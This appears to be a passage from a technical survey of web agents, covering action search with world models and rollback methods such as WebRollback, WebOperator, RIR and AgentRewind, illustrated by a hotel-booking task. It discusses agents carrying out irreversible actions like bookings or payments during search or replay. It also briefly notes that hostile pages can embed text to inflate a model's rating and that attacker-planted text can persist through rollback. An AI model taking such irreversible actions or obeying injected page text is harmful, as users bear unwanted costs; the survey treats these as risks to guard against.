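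Another approach is to train on many more websites. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million browsing trajectories from the open web and reports that its model worked better than GPT-5 as the predictor in this kind of search. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.2% overall in the matching test, but only 54% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects.

### Where the comparison breaks down

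Comparing five actions helps only if they lead to different outcomes. Koh and colleagues' software merges identical suggestions, but clicking a checkbox and clicking its label are different commands with the same effect, so all five candidates could be versions of the same mistake. When only one action makes sense, the other four may be irrelevant. Gu and colleagues found that predictions for irrelevant actions added noise, and that success fell when they removed the step that filters out such actions.

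Predictions also go wrong when a site has its own rules. Suppose the "free cancellation" filter keeps every hotel that has at least one refundable room. A world model would probably predict a list of refundable offers, although the cheapest price shown for each hotel may be for a non-refundable room. The agent could not tell this from the page before clicking. Extra training on a particular site sometimes helps. Gu and colleagues gave their smaller world model 25,000 examples from each of the three VisualWebArena sites. The success rate rose from 21.4% to 25.0% on the classifieds site but stayed at 15.9% on the Reddit site. They suspect the Reddit site's long, text-heavy pages were hard for the model to read.

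A correct prediction or a real page is of little use if the value function misjudges it. In Koh and colleagues' sample of 200 tasks, the agent completed 28.5% with one rating per page, 37.0% with the average of 20 ratings, and 43.5% when the benchmark's own answer replaced the ratings. Better judgement would have helped, but more than half of the tasks failed even with the benchmark's answer, so the search often never reached a page that solved the task.

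Yu and colleagues examined 80 searches and traced most errors to GPT-4o misreading pages. In one case, it mistook the cheapest product on the current page for the cheapest on the site, although the page listed the newest products first. Such errors are harder to catch when the same model proposes and judges actions, because it can misread the page the same way both times. A hostile page can also include text written to raise the score the model gives it.

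Small errors in judgement compound over a task. Gu and colleagues tested how GPT-4o's predictions and ratings scored known correct actions against wrong ones. The correct action scored at least as high as every alternative at 81% of decision points, but it did so at every decision point in only 52% of tasks.

When an agent compares actions by trying them in the browser, the search itself can do damage. At step 11 of the hotel task, the candidates might include placing the hold, opening the cancellation terms and going back to the results. Koh and colleagues' procedure carries out every candidate and then rates the resulting pages, so it would place the hold before rating that choice. They recommend blocking such actions with fixed rules or with a classifier that predicts which actions are irreversible. That check has to come before the trial, because a low rating afterwards doesn't cancel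 the hold.

Simulation avoids unwanted holds during the comparison, though the action the agent finally chooses is still real. A sensible compromise would be to open pages that are safe to read, but predict the results of actions such as placing a hold without taking them. The agent would then see the real cancellation terms before deciding. It would still have to recognise which actions are safe, and a button's label doesn't always make that clear.

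### Do stronger models still gain?

A model that usually picks the right action has less to gain from comparing actions at each step, though the early evidence for this is mixed. On VisualWebArena, search raised the success rate of the weaker Llama-3-70B from 7.6% to 16.7%, a larger gain than GPT-4o's. Part of Llama-3's gain may have come from GPT-4o, which rated the pages. On WebArena, GPT-4o gained more than Llama-3 did (4.2 percentage points versus 2.5).

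Reasoning models might do some of this comparison in their own chain of thought. An early one, o1-mini, didn't do it well enough to replace search. In Yu and colleagues' text-only test on the classifieds site, o1-mini completed 23.9% of tasks without search, compared with 22.2% for GPT-4o alone and 32.1% for GPT-4o with reflective tree search. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the 2026 experiment on WebArena-Lite still used GPT-4o as its agent, so it gives no direct evidence about current frontier models.

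Other improvements can also matter more than search. Koh and colleagues list a score of 43.1% on WebArena for AgentOccam, which gives the model better-designed input and doesn't use search. Their own search agent scored 19.2%. They argue that such improvements could be combined with search, but they didn't test this.

Stronger models may not be much better at choosing between actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports a test in which a model must rank the preferred action above four alternatives. GPT-5 succeeded 65.5% of the time and GPT-4o 60.3%. A trained ranker with only 7 billion parameters reached 72.7% when it also received predicted results.

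Even a small gain per step can matter on a long task. Suppose a strong model's suggestions are right 95% of the time, and the agent draws three independent suggestions at each step. When the three include both right and wrong actions, the value function picks a right one 80% of the time. Accuracy per step rises only from 95% to about 97%, but the success rate on the twelve-step hotel task rises from 54% to 71%.

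These numbers are made up, and the gain disappears if the model suggests the same action three times. The gain also depends on the quality of the value function. Picking at random from the mixed sets would give a right action 65% of the time, so a value function that did worse than that would make the agent less reliable than if it took the first suggestion.

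## Rollback: how an agent returns to an earlier state

Comparing actions in advance makes mistakes less likely but doesn't prevent them all. An agent needs a way back to an earlier state after a mistake, and an agent that searches in the browser also needs one to leave one branch and try the next. Going back is hard because the state includes much more than the page on the screen, and most methods restore only part of it.

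### What an earlier state includes

At step 5 of the hotel task, the agent's situation depends on five things:

- the page address, which on some sites includes the city, date and filters
- the contents of the page, such as typed text, ticked boxes and the scroll position
- the browser's storage, including the cookies that keep a user logged in
- the site's database, which holds the reservations and the number of free rooms
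- the agent's own context, meaning the thoughts, actions and observations in its input

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides a website's state into temporary state, such as page contents and open tabs, and persistent state, such as cookies and the database. Moving to another page clears the temporary state but leaves the persistent state unchanged.

A page's address alone doesn't identify its state, because a shopping cart can have the same address before and after someone adds an item. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of changes to existing websites, therefore stores the actions that led to each page as well as its address. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) treats two states as the same if the agent could continue from either without extra recovery steps. That requires the same page, filters, form values and login. But the comparison uses two screenshots, so it can't detect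 a reservation that neither shows.

### Four ways back

The simplest way for an agent to go back is to use the browser's back button. web.dev's *Back/forward cache* explains that browsers can keep a snapshot of a whole page in memory, including the data its scripts were using. Chrome, Firefox and Safari all do this, and according to Website Spec's *Back/forward cache (BFCache)* the snapshot also includes the scroll position. But some pages prevent it, for example by keeping a live connection to the server open. The browser then reloads the page, as Wilton notes in *Fix back/forward cache issues*, and typed text may disappear. When the browser does restore a page from memory, it doesn't contact the site, so a list of rooms may still show one that has sold out.

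The agent can also reopen an address it recorded earlier. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what this does to unfinished text. They typed drafts into test pages in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closed the tab and reopened the address. The final text came back only when the page had saved every change to the browser's local storage. Restoring the closed tab worked better for ordinary text boxes in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. The test used only two drafts on simple local pages, so it doesn't show how often real sites lose text.

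A third method is to replay the agent's earlier actions from a known starting page. This can rebuild a half-completed form, but it is slow and repeats any side effects those actions had. *SynWeaver* (2026), which generates training data for web agents, first closes a newly opened page or goes back, and replays from the start only if these quicker methods fail.

The most complete method is to save and restore the whole environment. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that cover both the agent's local state and remote state, but a user's agent can't save and restore a hotel's server. *PrecogUI* (2026), an agent for graphical interfaces, restores checkpoints only in emulators that support them. Elsewhere, it uses buttons such as Back or Close and checks the resulting screen.

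| Part of the state | Back button | Reopening the address | Replaying actions | Full environment snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page address | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Typed text, ticked boxes, scroll position | Sometimes | Only if the address or the site stores them | Usually, if the page hasn't changed | Yes |
| Cookies and login | No | No | No, and replay may change them again | Yes |
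| The site's database | No | No | No, and replay may repeat a change | Only if the snapshot includes the server |
| The agent's context | No | No | No | Only if the software saves it too |
| Sent messages and outside payments | No | No | No, and replay may repeat them | No |

An agent returns to an earlier state most reliably when little has changed. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) describes a website-testing agent whose backtracking succeeded 90% of the time after scrolling and 88% after clicks that changed the view or the page. These actions mostly affect what the browser displays.

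Restoring an agent's context without its environment can be worse than not rolling back at all. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's files and context to the same checkpoint. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% with the full system and 62.2% when it carried on after errors without rolling back. It completed 43.9% when the system restored only the context, and 65.9% when it restored only the files. These weren't web tasks, but the same mismatch could arise if a web agent deletes part of its history while the site keeps the changes the agent made.

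### WebRollback: letting the model choose where to return

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *WebRollback*, added two prompts to an ordinary web agent. The procedure after each action is:

1. A critique prompt asks the model to compare the pages before and after the action and answer "continue" or "back".
2. If the answer is "back", a rollback prompt gives the model the task, the critique and a numbered list of earlier steps. A label marks the steps that have a saved checkpoint.
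3. The model gives the number of one of those steps and writes a short lesson from the route it is abandoning.
4. The software opens the address recorded for that step and removes the later steps from the trajectory.
5. The next action prompt includes the lesson and the actions the agent has already tried from that page.

Most web agents have a "go back" action, but it moves only one page at a time. WebRollback can undo several steps at once. It also switches states less often than the best-first search of Koh and colleagues. On WebVoyager, Llama 3.3 averaged 3.2 switches per task with WebRollback and 5.3 with best-first search. Best-first search may leave the right route too early, because a page on that route can score poorly when nothing on it shows progress yet.

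Zhang and colleagues tested all three approaches on live websites with a limit of 16 steps, using GPT-4o to judge success:

| Model and tasks | No rollback | Best-first search | WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
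| GPT-4o, 100 sampled tasks | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

WebRollback had the best result in every row, but some of the differences are small. Only 42 Mind2Web-Live tasks remained after Zhang and colleagues removed sites they couldn't reach reliably, so a three-point gain there is one or two tasks. Qwen's 2.3-point gain on WebVoyager is also smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

The explanation for the gains is plausible, however. Without rollback, 19% of attempts got stuck and had to recover by restarting or going back repeatedly, compared with 7% with WebRollback. The benefit also depended on having enough steps left, since all three methods did about equally well with a limit of eight steps and the gap widened at higher limits. The average number of steps hardly changed, but this understates the extra computation because the critique prompt requires a model call after every action.

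Rollback didn't help models that were too weak for the task. Llama 3.1 8B completed about 3% of WebVoyager tasks with or without rollback. After training on trajectories from the larger Qwen model, Llama completed 33.9% without rollback and 37.4% with it.

WebRollback's main technical limitation is that it restores only the address, as do some other recent agents. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) returns the browser to the address stored for an earlier point in its plan, and *See and Remember* (2026) keeps a stack of addresses and goes back to the last one when a page looks useless. If the hotel site doesn't put filters in its addresses, reopening one may bring back an unfiltered list. If the site stores filters in a cookie, the wrong filter may still be active. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that payments and emails need separate handling. They also had to exclude sites including Booking, Amazon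 and Ryanair, where a wrong action could be expensive.

### WebOperator: checking the way back first

Dihan and colleagues' system, also called WebOperator, is a tree search that checks whether it has really reached the earlier state before continuing from it. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes up to three actions for the current page. A second prompt scores them against a checklist of subgoals without carrying them out.
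2. The software puts these actions in a queue with unused ones from earlier pages. It prefers safe actions and postpones those likely to change persistent state, which Dihan and colleagues call destructive.
3. If the chosen action belongs to an earlier page, the software finds the nearest checkpoint on the route there. A page qualifies as a checkpoint if reloading doesn't change it and its address differs from that of the page before it.
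4. The software opens the checkpoint in a second browser tab and repeats only the interactions still needed, such as scrolling or filling in a field.
5. Along the way, it compares the page with a snapshot from the first visit. If they don't match, it gives up on this return and selects another action. The original tab stays as it was.
6. If everything matches, the second tab replaces the original and the agent takes the chosen action.

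The comparison focuses on the element that the next action will use, which must have the same identifier, label, value and state as before. The surrounding part of the page must match too, but a new advertisement elsewhere doesn't block the return. SynWeaver first requires identical addresses, then compares lines of the two accessibility trees. Its comparison is looser in one respect, because it ignores all digits in those lines. This allows for changing prices, but it could also treat hotel lists for 14 and 15 November as the same page if the date isn't in the address.

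The second tab protects the page in the first tab but not the site, because tabs in the same browser normally share a login and use the same server. If the software mistakes a destructive action for a safe one, replaying it in the second tab could repeat its effect.

WebOperator checks whether an action is destructive both before and after taking it. Beforehand, it flags most button clicks and Enter key presses, with exceptions for buttons such as "back" and "search". Afterwards, it looks at the browser's network requests, since POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests often change data, while GET requests normally retrieve it. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance were destructive according to the second check.

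When the second test finds a destructive action, WebOperator discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new starting point, rather than trying to undo the action. This is sensible because a page saved before a purchase, for example, may no longer match the site. But the agent then can't use rollback to correct the purchase.

The first test treats every action as safe when the user isn't logged in. On a site that lets guests book without an account, WebOperator would therefore flag the hotel reservation only after making it.

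With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks, compared with 19.2% for the search agent of Koh and colleagues. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rollback, because WebOperator also has better ways of generating and filtering actions. ScribeAgent, which doesn't use tree search, had already reached 53.0%. Dihan and colleagues therefore added the components one at a time on the 155 tasks of WebArena-Lite:

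| Version | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step | 74 | 47.7% |
| Several varied actions, with invalid ones removed | 85 | 54.8% |
| With ordinary tree search added | 80 | 51.6% |
| With checkpoints and handling of destructive actions added | 80 | 51.6% |
| With the new rule for choosing actions added | 91 | 58.7% |
| With trial returns in a second tab added | 93 | 60.0% |

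More than half of the total improvement came before the agent could backtrack. Adding ordinary tree search then made the agent slightly worse. The rule for choosing actions brought the largest gain, although it relies on the labels for destructive actions from the row above. Testing the return in a second tab helped the agent complete only two more tasks, but this test may still prevent damage that the benchmark doesn't count.

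About 40% of the successful WebArena tasks involved at least one return to an earlier state. Dihan and colleagues describe these tasks as requiring a return, but some might have succeeded without one.

Dihan and colleagues also tested WebOperator on 129 WebVoyager tasks, where it completed 63.6%, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam, which does not use search. Only two of these tasks were on Booking. They warn that on sites that change constantly, every attempted return may fail the snapshot check, so the agent can only move forward.

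### BacktrackAgent: adding error detection

Going back is useful only if the agent notices that something is wrong. In *BacktrackAgent*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for mobile apps to check for errors after each action and retry if it finds one. The agent's generator proposes and carries out an action. Its verifier uses simple rules to check that the action was valid and changed the page. Its judger, a trained model, compares the pages before and after to decide whether the action helped. If either check fails, the agent returns to the previous page and its reflector proposes a different action, taking into account the ones already tried.

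With backtracking, the agent completed 54.1% of the tasks in Mobile3M, a dataset covering 49 apps, compared with 48.5% without it. Nearly all of this gain came from the judger. The verifier added less than half a percentage point because a wrong action often changes the page just as a correct one does.

The judger needed a screenshot of the page after the action. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with the old screenshot and a box drawn around the element the agent had clicked, backtracking improved success by only 0.7 points.

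Even the full system detected only 43.6% of wrong actions, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. The published rates imply that it correctly repaired only about 12% of all wrong actions, far below the 80% in the earlier calculation of compounding errors. It also turned some correct actions into wrong ones, and each step took about twice as long. There was still an overall gain, so even a modest repair rate can help.

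Backtracking is easier in Mobile3M than in a live app because the dataset contains recorded pages for the possible actions, so the agent can return to the previous page without undoing anything. Wu and colleagues' other dataset, Auto-UI, also consists of recorded mobile tasks. Neither dataset shows whether the method can restore a real app after a purchase, or how well it works on a desktop.

### A wrong date that rollback can repair

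Suppose the agent enters 15 November instead of 14 November at step 3 of the hotel task. It runs the search, applies the right filter and opens a hotel. At step 8, it sees the wrong date above the list of rooms. A system like WebOperator could recover this way:

1. The agent chooses to return to the moment after it entered "Lisbon" and before it entered the date.
2. The nearest checkpoint is the site's front page, so the software opens that address in a second tab.
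3. It types "Lisbon" again and compares the date field with the stored snapshot.
4. The field is empty, as it was before. The second tab replaces the first.
5. The agent enters 14 November and repeats the search, filter and sorting steps.

If an agent searches for a hotel room for the wrong date, rollback works because the agent has only looked at information. The wrong date exists only in the search, and the hotel has no record of a reservation.

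The snapshot check is useful even in this simple case. If the site had stored the last search in a cookie, the front page might load with 15 November already filled in. WebOperator would detect the difference and abandon the return, while an agent that restored only the address might miss it. If the results page has a date field, though, changing the date there is quicker than going back and keeps the other settings.

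### A confirmed booking that it cannot

Now suppose the agent doesn't notice the date until after step 11, when the site confirms a reservation for 15 November. Returning to a page does not reverse the effect of an action taken there. The back button may reopen the guest form, and the recorded address may reopen the search page, but the hotel still has the reservation. Replaying the earlier actions could press the booking button a second time.

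Restoring a snapshot of the agent's own computer could make things worse. The confirmation page would disappear from the browser, and if the software also restored the agent's context, the agent might have no record of the booking. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that restoring an agent's checkpoint doesn't normally restore outside systems such as mailboxes and payment services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that retries after a restore can repeat a payment.

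The agent can still try to cancel the reservation, but it should check that the cancellation has gone through before booking the right night.

Cancellation also shows why a simple division into reversible and irreversible actions is too crude. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, which could apply to the hotel task like this:

| Class | What recovery requires | Example action |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changed | Reading the cancellation terms |
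| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private list of hotels after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Booking a room with free cancellation |
| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process | Booking a non-refundable room that the hotel may agree to release |
| Irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Sending the guest's passport details to the wrong hotel |

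Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A hotel booking normally fails the last two conditions, because the agent can't edit the hotel's database and the hotel has already received the reservation.

The same button can belong to different classes depending on the room's terms, and even people may find the classes hard to assign. Waghmare and Sufi had draft ratings for a registry of software tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. His final ratings matched the drafts for only 75 of 148 tools.

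Even someone with full control of the data may not want to restore an earlier version. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased every edit someone else had made afterwards. A booking site that restored yesterday's database to remove one mistaken reservation would likewise lose all the reservations other guests had made since.

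## Deciding when to go back, how far, and what to remember

An agent that can return to an earlier page still has to decide when to do so. It may abandon a search that would have worked if it goes back too early, and waiting too long may mean it has already reserved the wrong room. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu and colleagues split recovery into three decisions: when to go back, where to resume, and what to remember from the abandoned attempt. Their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), wraps an existing model without retraining it and uses that model to make all three decisions.

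### When to go back

RIR's reviewer runs at the agent's request or on a schedule. To request a review, the agent calls a tool and gives a reason for going back, but it can't choose which state to return to. The call itself changes nothing, and the reviewer can refuse the request. If the agent hasn't acted since the last rollback, the software rejects the request without calling the reviewer, because going back would only recreate the same state.

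The reviewer's instructions favour continuing, because an action that has no effect may only need some preparation. For example, a search button may not work until the agent enters a city. The reviewer should choose rollback when the agent keeps repeating itself or stops learning anything new.

If the reviewer lets the agent continue, it also rates how urgently the attempt needs another look. This rating, $\rho$, runs from 0 to 1 and sets the number of steps until the next review:

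$$L = L_{\min} + (1 - \rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

By default, the interval before the next review ranges from 8 steps at an urgency of 0 to 4 steps at an urgency of 1. An urgency of 0.75 gives $4 + 0.25 \times 4 = 5$ steps.

RIR starts with an interval of six, so the first review in the hotel task would come after step 6, when the agent has ticked "free breakfast" and sorted the list. If the reviewer is suspicious but not certain and rates the urgency at 0.75, the next scheduled review would come after step 11, and the agent would already have placed the hold. An urgency of 1 would move that review to just before the hold. The formula doesn't account for what the next action will do, so a web agent would also need a review before any action it can't undo.

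### How far to go back

RIR saves a checkpoint before every action. Once the reviewer approves a rollback, a first prompt uses the reviewer's diagnosis to find a short span of checkpoints where the failure probably began. A second prompt compares descriptions of the states in that span and picks the latest one that is free of the problem:

$$r = \max\{\, i \in [l, u] : \text{Escape}(C_i, f) = 1 \,\}$$

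Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the span, $C_i$ is the checkpoint before action $i$, and $f$ is the diagnosis. Escape equals 1 if restoring that checkpoint removes the condition that caused the failure. A language model makes this judgement, so the formula describes the goal but doesn't guarantee that the system finds the right checkpoint.

If the agent reads "non-refundable" at step 8, the span might run from step 4 to step 6. The checkpoint before step 5 is the best choice because it has the right city and date and no filter. The one before step 6 still has the wrong filter. The one before step 4 would also work, but the agent would have to repeat the search.

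The choice is harder when the diagnosis is wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a run in ALFWorld, a household simulation, in which the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop but first picked up a hand towel. Because it could hold only one object, every later attempt to pick something up failed. The reviewer attributed the failures to the sink and the other objects. Six of the nine rollbacks returned to the same point, where the agent was still holding the towel. In one of those six, the system chose that checkpoint partly because the agent would keep the towel.

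Even without such a misdiagnosis, the latest checkpoint may be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a technically sound checkpoint can contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. It therefore evaluates the choice of checkpoint separately from whether the agent completes the task. Otherwise, an agent that restored rejected work and then repaired it would seem to have chosen well.

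### What to remember

Before restoring the checkpoint, RIR extracts lessons from the steps it is about to discard. It stores them outside the checkpoints, so the rollback doesn't erase them. The memory has four parts:

| What RIR keeps | Example from the hotel task |
|---|---|
| The goal | Hold the cheapest refundable room in Lisbon for 14 November |
| Facts about the environment | The "free breakfast" box is directly above "free cancellation" |
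| Past attempts | An earlier attempt reached the results by entering the city and date |
| Analysis of the latest failure | With only the breakfast filter on, the cheapest room was non-refundable |

The goal stays fixed, facts and past attempts accumulate, and each new failure analysis replaces the last. RIR leaves out claims about the abandoned state, such as "the breakfast filter is on", because the rollback should have made them false.

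The instructions also require each failure to be recorded with the conditions under which it happened. "This hotel has no refundable rooms on 14 November" is a more useful lesson than "This hotel doesn't work", which could stop the agent from considering the hotel for any other date.

Wrong lessons also survive a rollback. In the towel run, the memory recorded that the agent couldn't pick up the cloth. The fourth rollback was the first to go back far enough to empty the agent's hand, but the agent took the towel again, while the memory still discouraged it from trying the cloth. It then ran out of steps. Text planted by an attacker could survive a rollback in the same way.

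A lesson can also be too vague to help. In another run, the agent had to make red paper and found a recipe that said to mix paper with red paint. It read the recipe 13 times but never tried to mix anything. In its reflections, the agent kept suggesting that it needed the correct name or method for handling the paper, and it made 39 failed attempts to refer to it. Yu and colleagues picked these runs as illustrations and gave the agent extra steps, so the runs don't show how common such failures are.

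*ChronoMem* (2026) makes the opposite choice about memory. It saves a copy of the agent's entire long-term memory after every change and can restore an earlier copy when someone asks in ordinary language. Restoring a copy from before the false lesson about the cloth would remove that lesson, along with every correct lesson the agent had learned since that copy.

RIR's memory also has no field for effects that remain after a rollback, such as a hold on a room. The instructions for writing the memory say that the rollback has undone the earlier state, so the memory must not present past achievements as current facts. It might therefore list a hold as a past achievement, and on the next attempt the agent could reasonably assume that the hold no longer exists.

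### What the experiments found

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on three benchmarks. Besides ALFWorld, they used ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and files. They compared RIR with Reflexion and other recovery methods, and with ReAct, a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The table gives average success rates across the three benchmarks:

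| Model | ReAct | Best rival | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.20% | 43.91% (Reflexion) | 47.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 62.86% (ReAct) | 69.43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91% | 73.50% (Reflexion) | 76.54% |

With DeepSeek-V3, all four rival recovery methods did worse on average than ReAct, which has no recovery procedure. A badly timed or poorly informed intervention can evidently do more harm than the errors it corrects.

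RIR had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with the strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion scored 52.63% and RIR 50.66%. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the 24-step limit, which left few steps for exploring after a rollback. Reflexion also had the advantage of two attempts, each with its own 24-step limit.

RIR's lead was smaller in an additional test with Qwen3.8-27B. Reflexion combined with GA-Rollback, an earlier rollback system, averaged 74.79%, 1.75 points below RIR.

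To separate the effects of rollback and reflection, Yu and colleagues ran versions of RIR with only one of them on 271 ScienceWorld tasks:

| Model | ReAct | Rollback alone | Reflection alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.37% | 35.42% | 33.95% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.89% | 69.37% | 70.48% | 76.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.11% | 74.17% | 75.64% | 79.70% |

With DeepSeek-V3, rollback alone solved four more tasks than ReAct, reflection alone solved seven more, and both together solved 24 more, which suggests that each makes the other more useful. The other two models don't show this effect. The combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains with Qwen3.8-27B and is smaller than the sum with Qwen3-14B. Using both still worked best for every model.

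Intervening more often didn't help. With DeepSeek-V3, Yu and colleagues replaced the adjustable review interval with a fixed one and still let the agent request reviews. This version averaged more reviews (7.8 vs. 7.1) and rollbacks (1.2 vs. 0.9) per task than full RIR, but its success rate was lower (69.00% vs. 76.75%).

They credit the better timing of the adjustable interval, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the agent couldn't request reviews, the adjustable interval did slightly worse than the fixed one (72.32% versus 74.54%). With Qwen3-14B, the fixed and adjustable versions of the full system were almost tied. The results are averages of three runs without margins of error, so differences of a few tasks may be due to chance.

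None of the three benchmarks tests browser navigation. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are simulations that software can reset and replay. Agents in GAIA can browse the web, but RIR restores only their context and local files. The experiments therefore don't show whether RIR could restore a filter, a login or a shopping cart on a real website.

### Why the theorem guarantees no gain

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem that compares RIR with more limited recovery mechanisms. Some can only restart from the beginning, and others always go back the same number of steps. RIR can return to any available checkpoint, including the ones those mechanisms would choose. If the memory options and budgets are the same, every policy open to a limited mechanism $j$ is therefore also open to RIR. It follows that

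$$V^*(\Pi_{\text{RIR}}) \geq V^*(\Pi_j)$$

$\Pi$ is the set of policies available to each mechanism, and $V^*$ is the highest success probability that policies in the set can reach or approach. Extra options can't lower $V^*$, because a policy can ignore them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the real system finds the best policy. Suppose restarting the hotel task leads to success 60% of the time and returning to the checkpoint before step 5 leads to success 80% of the time. The best policy that is free to choose where to return succeeds 80% of the time. But a selector that keeps returning to step 6, where the wrong filter is still on, could easily do worse than one that always restarts.

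Something similar happened in the experiments with Qwen3.8-27B on ScienceWorld. A version of RIR that selected its checkpoint directly, without first narrowing the search to a span, completed 71.96% of tasks, while a version that couldn't roll back completed 75.64%. The paper calls the theorem "a capacity statement rather than a performance guarantee".

### How GA-Rollback and AgentRewind decide

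*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GA-Rollback, in which one model acts and a second, called the assistant, checks each action and its result. AgentRewind, Zhuang and colleagues' system for restoring files and context together, lets the agent decide when to go back, how far, and what to remember.

| Decision | GA-Rollback | AgentRewind | RIR |
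|---|---|---|---|
| When | The assistant finds an error | The agent decides to go back | The agent or a schedule triggers a review, and the reviewer decides |
| Where | Before the earliest error found, up to a maximum distance | A checkpoint the agent picks from a list | The latest checkpoint in the suspect span that is free of the problem |
| What | The assistant's feedback and past mistakes | Notes the agent writes at each rewind | Goal, facts, past attempts and latest failure |

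GA-Rollback has two safeguards against unnecessary rollbacks. In ALFWorld, the assistant waits until the agent has taken six steps, because searching several rooms can look like a mistake before the agent has found anything. With Qwen2.5-14B, removing the wait lowered success from 88.1% to 80.6%. GA-Rollback also ignores the assistant's feedback if the assistant gave the tokens in it an average probability below 0.93. This average is a rough measure of confidence, and a model can be confident but wrong.

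Its most relevant test for web agents used WebShop, the simulated shop. With Qwen2.5-14B, GA-Rollback raised success on 500 tasks from 34.0% to 41.2%, or to 45.2% when combined with Reflexion. GA-Rollback used about six times as many tokens as acting directly. With GPT-4o, it solved only two more of 200 tasks than acting directly, although the combination with Reflexion solved 14 more.

Yu and colleagues got worse results when they ran GA-Rollback with DeepSeek-V3. It averaged 47.72% across their benchmarks, about 15 points below ReAct, and made nearly three rollbacks per ScienceWorld task. They were testing it as a competitor to their own method, so their settings may not have suited it. Still, the contrast suggests that GA-Rollback's safeguards don't work equally well for every model and task.

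AgentRewind depends heavily on the agent's notes. An agent that rewinds and forgets why can repeat the same mistake. With rewinding but no notes, GPT-5.4's success rate on the 82 engineering tasks fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, below the 62.2% it achieved without rewinding.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested an agent that restarted from the beginning after each failure, with a record of what had gone wrong. It completed 78.0% of tasks. Much of the improvement over never rewinding is therefore possible without choosing a checkpoint. With the weaker GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind completed 51.2% of tasks and restarting completed 43.1%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

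In one task, going back to a well-chosen checkpoint worked better than continuing or restarting. The agent had repaired a software library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files. When it continued, it couldn't recreate the files exactly. Restarting recovered the files but lost the repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the tool ran, kept the repairs and finished the task.

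Zhuang and colleagues also resumed each of 50 stuck runs with and without the option to rewind. The agent recovered in 15 runs with the option and four without it.

In all these experiments, the agent had help noticing its errors, which it would not get on a booking site. After each submission, a program returned the first requirement the agent had failed to meet, and with AgentRewind the feedback also included a prompt to consider going back.

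### Learning to use a rewind

A model that can rewind won't necessarily use that ability well. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on Minesweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. After standard reinforcement learning, the model did slightly worse on all four when it could rewind. On Minesweeper, its success rate fell from 54.6% to 51.6%.

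They then trained the model to rewind and reflect, in a system called ReTRAIL. The training compares different continuations from the same earlier state and rewards the more successful ones. It scores each reflection by the difference in progress between the new branch and the abandoned one:

$$r^{\text{ref}} = v^+ - v^-$$

If the abandoned branch completed two subgoals and the new one completes four, the reflection gets a reward of 2. This measures the reflection's value only indirectly, because the new branch might have completed more subgoals even without it.

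After this training, the option to rewind improved success on all four benchmarks, by between 1.3 points on ALFWorld and 10.9 points on Sokoban. Short reflections also worked better than the full record of the abandoned branch. When the model could make up to three attempts at Minesweeper, it succeeded 95.3% of the time with reflections and 69.7% with the full record. On Sokoban, the figures were 93.7% and 87.2%.

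Minesweeper is unusually well suited to rewinding because an agent that hits a mine learns where the mine is, then returns to the board as it was before the explosion. A web agent can learn this way only from mistakes without lasting effects, such as opening a hotel page and finding no refundable rooms.

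## Rewriting recovery procedures as chains of thought for training

Recovery procedures that run outside a model need extra model calls on every task. Training can move much of this computation to before the agent is deployed. To build WebCoT, Hu and colleagues ran recovery procedures on a set of training tasks, rewrote the results as chains of thought, and fine-tuned a model on them. The trained agent has no separate reviewer, world model or search. It writes one passage of reasoning before each action, which can now include a plan, a comparison of several actions or a decision to go back.

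### Turning attempts into training text

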